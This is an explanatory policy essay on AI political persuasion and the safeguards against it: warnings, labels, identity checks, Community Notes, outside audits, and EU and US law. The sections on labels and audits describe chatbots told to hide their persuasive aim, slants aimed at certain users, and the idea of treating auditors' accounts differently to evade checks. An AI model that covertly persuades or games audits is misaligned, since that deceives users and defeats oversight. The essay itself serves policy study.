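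A company that supplies the AI can create a difference by deciding which positions its models will argue for. Hackenburg's team warns that power could then pass from the users of persuasive AI to its suppliers, even if every user had equal access. The conspiracy experiments described earlier show that this is feasible, since GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory it had been told to defend. Competition between suppliers limits this power, because a campaign that one company turns away can go to another or train an open model to persuade. Competition would limit it much less if the few leading companies all refused to let their models argue for the same position.

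On many questions only one side has organised. A company that wants a favourable clause in a tax bill may face no opponent, because each taxpayer would lose too little to notice. AI could help a watchdog or an opposition party search every bill for such clauses, and rival politicians have a good reason to publicise them. But if the clause is found only after the vote, a campaign that persuades everyone it was a mistake still has to get the law changed.

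A first mover can also gain a lasting advantage by changing what people see later. In the experiment on X's algorithm, people kept following the accounts it had introduced to them. A rival's reply might never reach them, or might reach them alongside daily posts from the first mover's side. Here too, the rival can compete for followers, but it starts at a disadvantage.

Control of the channel is the hardest advantage to counter. A party can reply to a television ad because it can see the ad, but it cannot see what a chatbot tells a voter in private. Competing companies, journalists and parties can test the chatbot and publish its answers, but a slant that appeared only for certain users would be much harder to detect.

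Users can also leave a platform. Participants in the experiment in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* noticed some bias, but it is less certain that they would leave because of it. The Indian users who moved to other apps did so after their feed became less engaging, and few people in the experiment on hostile posts noticed that their feeds had been rearranged. Competition between platforms may therefore discourage dull feeds more reliably than biased ones, especially if the bias suits the user.

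Biased platforms of equal size could push people further apart, even if their effects on average opinion cancelled out. Suppose half the public uses a chatbot that moves its users 2 points to the left, and the other half uses one that moves its users 2 points to the right. Average opinion stays the same, but if left-leaning people chose the first chatbot and right-leaning people the second, the gap between the two halves grows by 4 points.

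## Which safeguards limit the steering of opinion?

Competition between persuaders does not always limit the steering of opinion, especially where one company controls the channel, so researchers and governments have looked for other safeguards. Each tries to stop messages from reaching people, convincing them, spreading further or altering an official decision. Warnings have the best evidence. In experiments, telling people that a chatbot may be trying to persuade them cut its persuasive effect by about half. The evidence for most other safeguards is weaker, and nearly all of them also burden honest speakers.

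### Keeping fake accounts away from voters

A platform can make mass manipulation harder by requiring each account to belong to a real person. The check might use an official document, a face scan or a digital certificate from a trusted body. Schroeder and colleagues consider stronger proof of identity one of the most promising defences against AI swarms, though they cite no test of it. They also note that millions of internet users have no official identification, that biometric checks threaten privacy, and that dissidents and whistleblowers may depend on anonymity for their safety. A trusted body could reduce the risk to dissidents and whistleblowers by confirming that a user is human without giving the platform the user's name.

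Verification fails if operators hijack or rent verified accounts, or if real people paste in text that an AI wrote. Charging for accounts can also fail, because a small operation would pay little. At a dollar each, a million fake accounts would cost a million dollars, but the 80 agents that shifted opinion in the simulation by He and colleagues would cost $80.

Platforms can also look for accounts that behave too similarly to be independent. This judges conduct instead of content, so nobody has to rule on what is true. But AI agents can vary their wording and timing, and genuine movements coordinate too. Suppose 10,000 of a platform's million accounts are fake, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 2% of the real ones. It would flag 9,000 fake accounts and 19,800 real ones, so deleting every flagged account would silence more than two real users for each fake account removed.

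Limits on political targeting restrict the use of personal data to choose who sees a message. In experiments, tailoring an argument to the listener makes it only slightly more persuasive, so such limits mainly make persuadable voters harder to find. That also hurts small parties and charities, which can't afford to advertise to everyone. People running covert accounts can ignore the limits.

### Labels and warnings

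Labelling a message as AI-generated does not seem to make it less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had 1,601 Americans read an AI-written argument for one of four little-discussed policies. Some were told that an AI had written it, some were told that a human expert had, and some were told nothing about who wrote it. Support for the policies rose by 9.74 points on average, and the labels made no significant difference to the increase.

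*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments with an AI label less persuasive than those without one. But Gallegos and colleagues point out that people's ratings of a message do not always match its effect on their opinions.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested labels in live conversations in which a chatbot argued for a policy with 1,500 UK adults. In the group that saw a prominent "AI-generated" label, opinions moved as far as they did without it. Another group saw the same label plus the chatbot's actual instructions, including the side it would take and the order to hide its aim, which cut the shift from about 13 points to 6.3. The label alone probably failed because people already knew what it disclosed. In every group, 98 to 99% of participants knew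 they were talking to an AI.

A warning can make a chatbot less persuasive without revealing its instructions. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Some participants were told that language models can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate and may present one side of an issue. These warnings reduced persuasion by 48% on average, but this was only about 2 points on a 100-point scale because the chatbots had little effect on some topics even without a warning. Also telling participants which side the chatbot would argue for made no detectable difference.

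*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested warnings of political bias on 2,144 Americans. Each participant held a view that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that every job an immigrant takes is one fewer for a citizen. ChatGPT, instructed to stay truthful, argued for the economists' view. Beforehand, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the opposing party. Others also read about donations by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and saw a photo of him with one of that party's leaders.

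| What people learned beforehand | Effect on persuasion |
|---|---|
| An AI wrote the message | No detectable change |
| They are talking to an AI | No detectable change |
| AI systems may have some bias | No detectable change |
| AI can be prompted to persuade or manipulate | 46% less |
| The chatbot's aim and instructions | About half |
| The AI's training data favours the other party | 23% less |
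| The same, plus its maker's political ties | 28% less |

The warnings that worked gave people a reason to think the chatbot or its maker was not on their side, which a vague notice about bias did not do. The studies used different models and topics, so their exact percentages are not comparable.

Such warnings also make good arguments less persuasive. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, 34.4% of people without a warning gave up their misconception entirely, compared with 22.1% of those who got the strongest warning. The people who got that warning wrote more and argued back rather than tuning out. A politician could therefore make an accurate chatbot less persuasive by telling supporters that it belongs to the other side. Orchinik and Rand found that a more general warning did not significantly reduce trust in AI, but they did not test whether it also weakened accurate corrections.

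In all these experiments the warning came just before the conversation, from researchers who knew what the chatbot would do. A covert operator would not give a warning, and a campaign could misstate its aims. People may also stop noticing a warning they see every day. A lesson at school would not need the operator's cooperation, but nobody has shown that the protection lasts for months.

Developers can restrict the chatbot itself. Costello and colleagues found that GPT-4o was much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories when instructed to argue only from accurate claims. However, an operator who writes the instructions or runs an open model can leave that requirement out.

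### Rewarding approval from both sides

A platform could slow the spread of one-sided messages by promoting posts that appeal to both political camps. One of the five rankings that Stray and colleagues tested replaced political posts with others that a language model predicted both average Republicans and average Democrats would find valuable. On its own, this ranking did not detectably reduce affective polarization, but it reduced the time people spent on X, which gives the company a reason not to adopt it.

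The experiment measured hostility between the parties, so it does not show whether such a ranking would stop a campaign for a particular policy. An operator could write posts that appeal to both sides, and the ranking would help spread them. A new or unpopular cause with few supporters on either side would find it harder to reach people.

Community Notes, a feature of X, applies the same principle to corrections. Users propose notes that add context to a misleading post, and other users rate them. The software treats each rating as the sum of four parts:

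rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's position × note's position)

The positions are numbers that the software infers from past ratings, and in practice they roughly follow politics. If only one camp likes a note, the last term accounts for most of its good ratings and its helpfulness score stays low. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, shows that the number of ratings also matters:

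helpfulness = r × k ÷ (k + 9)

Here k is the number of ratings, and r is the average support left after subtracting the other three parts. A note needs a helpfulness score of at least 0.40 to appear. A note with an r of 0.6 needs 18 ratings to reach that score, and one with an r of 0.5 needs 36. The rule protects against a handful of friends approving a bad note, but it also delays good notes.

Delay weakens the effect of community notes. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) tracked 40,078 posts in 2023 and compared those that received a note with a weighted average of similar posts whose proposed notes never appeared. Notes reduced reposts by 46.1% after they were attached, but by only 11.6% over a post's whole life, which implies that about three-quarters of the reposts had happened before the note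 arrived.

Most community notes are never published. According to Laprevotte, X publishes about 9% of them, on average 26 hours after the post, and Meta publishes 6% in its own version. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found that 87.9% of notes on health posts never got enough ratings for a verdict. Laprevotte's alternative rule would publish a note once its ratings were stronger than those of several notes that X had already accepted. On past data, the rule published 35,945 notes that X had not, but the notes that both published appeared a median of only 0.9 hours sooner.

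X has increased the supply of notes by letting AI systems propose them, while people still decide which ones appear. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on the feature at X's parent company, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that the company's own AI writer produced 52% of the notes shown in June 2026. On 42% of the posts with a published note, all the published notes came from an AI. The company's writer runs on versions of Grok, the chatbot whose instructions someone changed in May 2025. Users can reject a slanted note, but they may not notice which posts the AI leaves without a note. The company has published the writer's code, which makes a hidden bias easier to find, and people can still write the missing notes.

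An organised group can also attack the ratings. Laprevotte cites simulations in which a coordinated group making up 5 to 20% of raters could keep a helpful note from appearing, and other work on accounts that pretend to be from the opposite camp. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) found that the software classified notes very accurately when every simulated user rated every note, but less accurately when users preferred to rate notes from their own side, as real people often do. A campaign that uses only true statements may also give the note-writers nothing to correct.

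### Checking who is writing to officials

Public offices can verify that each submission comes from a real person who lives in the area. This would work better than a limit on volume against small campaigns like the one that swayed Michigan's legislators. An operator would need only a few invented constituents for such a campaign, and an address check could expose them. The check would not detect letters that an interest group wrote for real residents with their consent.

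Schmitz and colleagues recommend building digital identity into the services most exposed to agentic flooding, partly because it lets an office limit the number of requests per person. More than 100 jurisdictions have some form of digital identity system, though quality varies widely. A limit would not make requests shorter or simpler, and 76 of their 84 cases involved longer or more complex requests. People without the right documents or a smartphone would also need another way to submit requests.

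Fees are quicker to introduce, but they deter poor people more than well-funded campaigns, and many countries forbid them for welfare applications. Puzzles that test whether a visitor is human no longer work reliably, because AI can solve them.

The law could also require lobbyists to disclose their use of AI. US federal law makes them report their clients, issues and spending every quarter, but not the software they use. Judging by the experiments with labels, a "written with AI" label would give a legislator little information, and it might discredit someone who used a chatbot to make up for poor English. Knowing who paid for a campaign would be more useful. Federal lobbying reports do not cover campaigns that only urge the public to write to officials, so organisers can often keep the funder's name private.

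### What an outside audit can find

Auditors can look for a hidden slant by sending a chatbot the same questions every day and comparing its answers. A sudden change on the scale of Grok's would show up at once. Smaller changes take more questions to detect because a chatbot's answers vary even when its slant hasn't changed. If auditors classify each answer as favourable to a policy or not, the favourable share has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points with 100 answers and about 2 with 2,000.

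This method captures only what the chatbot tells the auditor. A real user's chatbot may draw on months of earlier conversations and may raise a subject only when an opportunity arises. The chatbot in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* argued against each person's existing view, so an auditor who averaged its answers to supporters and opponents of a universal basic income could have found no slant.

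Auditors can create accounts with invented histories, but a narrowly targeted slant would still be hard to find. If it affected 1% of users, a random sample of 200 accounts would have an 87% chance of including at least one affected account, but would include only two on average, too few to distinguish a slant from ordinary variation. A company might also recognise the auditors' accounts and treat them differently, much as Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect emissions tests.

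Users could provide some of the missing evidence by donating their real conversations, though volunteers may not be typical users. Regulators could inspect the company's instructions, training data and logs. That would be the strongest check, but it could expose millions of private conversations to the state.

### The law in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services must assess "systemic risks" every year, including harm to civic discourse and elections, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. The assessment must consider their recommendation systems and any manipulation by fake or automated accounts. They must also pay for an independent audit, give approved researchers access to data and offer a feed that does not rely on profiling. Fines can reach 6% of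 worldwide turnover.

The law does not define how much risk is acceptable, so much depends on enforcement. In December 2024 the European Commission began investigating whether TikTok had done enough to protect Romania's election. A year later it fined X €120 million, partly because X sold "verified" badges without properly checking who was behind the accounts. The law covers a chatbot only if it works as a search engine or forms part of a platform.

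The EU's regulation on political advertising has applied in full since 10 October 2025. Every political ad must carry a label and name its sponsor. Online advertisers may use personal data to target people only if those people provided it themselves and explicitly agreed to its use for political ads, and may not build profiles from sensitive data such as religion or political opinions. Sponsors from outside the EU may not buy ads about a vote in the three months before it. Meta and Google responded to the regulation by ending political advertising in the EU, which also closed a channel that honest campaigns had used. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that the regulation does not govern chatbots, but they see its requirement to disclose who is persuading whom as a better model than a plain AI label.

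Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned AI that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision and leads to a choice that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. It does not cover a chatbot that argues with accurate facts. The Act does not specify whether a changed vote counts as significant harm.

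The act also classes AI systems intended to influence elections or voting behaviour as high-risk. Their makers must manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. Software that only helps a campaign with its logistics is exempt. A general-purpose chatbot that happens to influence voters is also not covered, because it was not "intended" to do so. These duties were to start on 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027.

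The duty to tell people they are talking to an AI did start on 2 August 2026. It covers more chatbots than any other part of the act, but this kind of disclosure made no difference in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment.

### Political deepfakes and American courts

More than half of US states have laws on political deepfakes. Some ban deceptive ones close to an election, and others require a disclaimer. In 2019, Texas made it a crime to publish a deepfake video within 30 days of an election in order to hurt a candidate or influence the result. The law does not cover videos released earlier in the campaign, which have more time to spread.

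California's attempt to go further failed in court. Christopher Kohls, who had used an AI-generated voice to parody a Kamala Harris campaign ad, sued over two laws passed in 2024. The first banned materially deceptive election content for 120 days before a vote and required parodies to carry a label so large that it would have filled the screen in Kohls's video. In August 2025 a federal judge struck it down for violating the First Amendment's protection of free speech. He also blocked the second, which required large platforms to remove or label such content, because a federal statute shields platforms from liability for what their users post. In January 2026 another federal judge struck down a similar law in Hawaii.

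These rulings leave more room for rules that only require disclosure in paid ads, and American courts have often upheld such rules. The rules are useful only if campaigns follow them and states enforce them. Most of the AI campaign videos in the Wesleyan Media Project's 2026 count had no disclaimer, although not every state requires one.

### Free speech and government power

Most political persuasion is lawful, and much of it is valuable. A rule strict enough to stop every misleading argument would also stop satire, exaggeration and honest mistakes. Rules that require speakers to identify themselves raise a separate objection, because people with unpopular opinions may need anonymity to express them safely. The US Supreme Court gave this reason in 1995 when it struck down an Ohio ban on anonymous campaign leaflets. Defenders of regulation reply that an AI agent has no such need, and that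 a thousand invented citizens can drown out real ones. This is a good argument for removing fake accounts, but not for restricting a person who openly uses AI to make a case.

The officials who enforce these safeguards also have opinions to promote. Schroeder and colleagues point out that domestic politicians are often among the most prolific sources of misleading content, and warn that governments could use badly designed rules to punish selected platforms. They are especially wary of official AI agents that reply to propaganda, because a government could use these agents to suppress dissent or help those already in power. They would allow them only with clear labels, public criteria and independent oversight.

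Governments can also influence chatbots by buying them. DiGiuseppe and Robison mention President Trump's 2025 order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", after which officials moved to require companies to measure the political bias of AI they sell to federal agencies. Measuring bias could expose a slant that a company had hidden. But it requires a definition of neutrality, and a company that wants government contracts has a reason to adopt the government's definition for all its users.

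This danger is smaller when a safeguard leaves the judgement to many people or when outsiders can check it. Outsiders can recalculate Community Notes' decisions because it publishes its ratings and code, but they cannot do the same for a secret order to remove posts. Rules that require sponsors to identify themselves give officials less power than rules about which arguments are acceptable, though a hostile government could still use the disclosed names to find its opponents.
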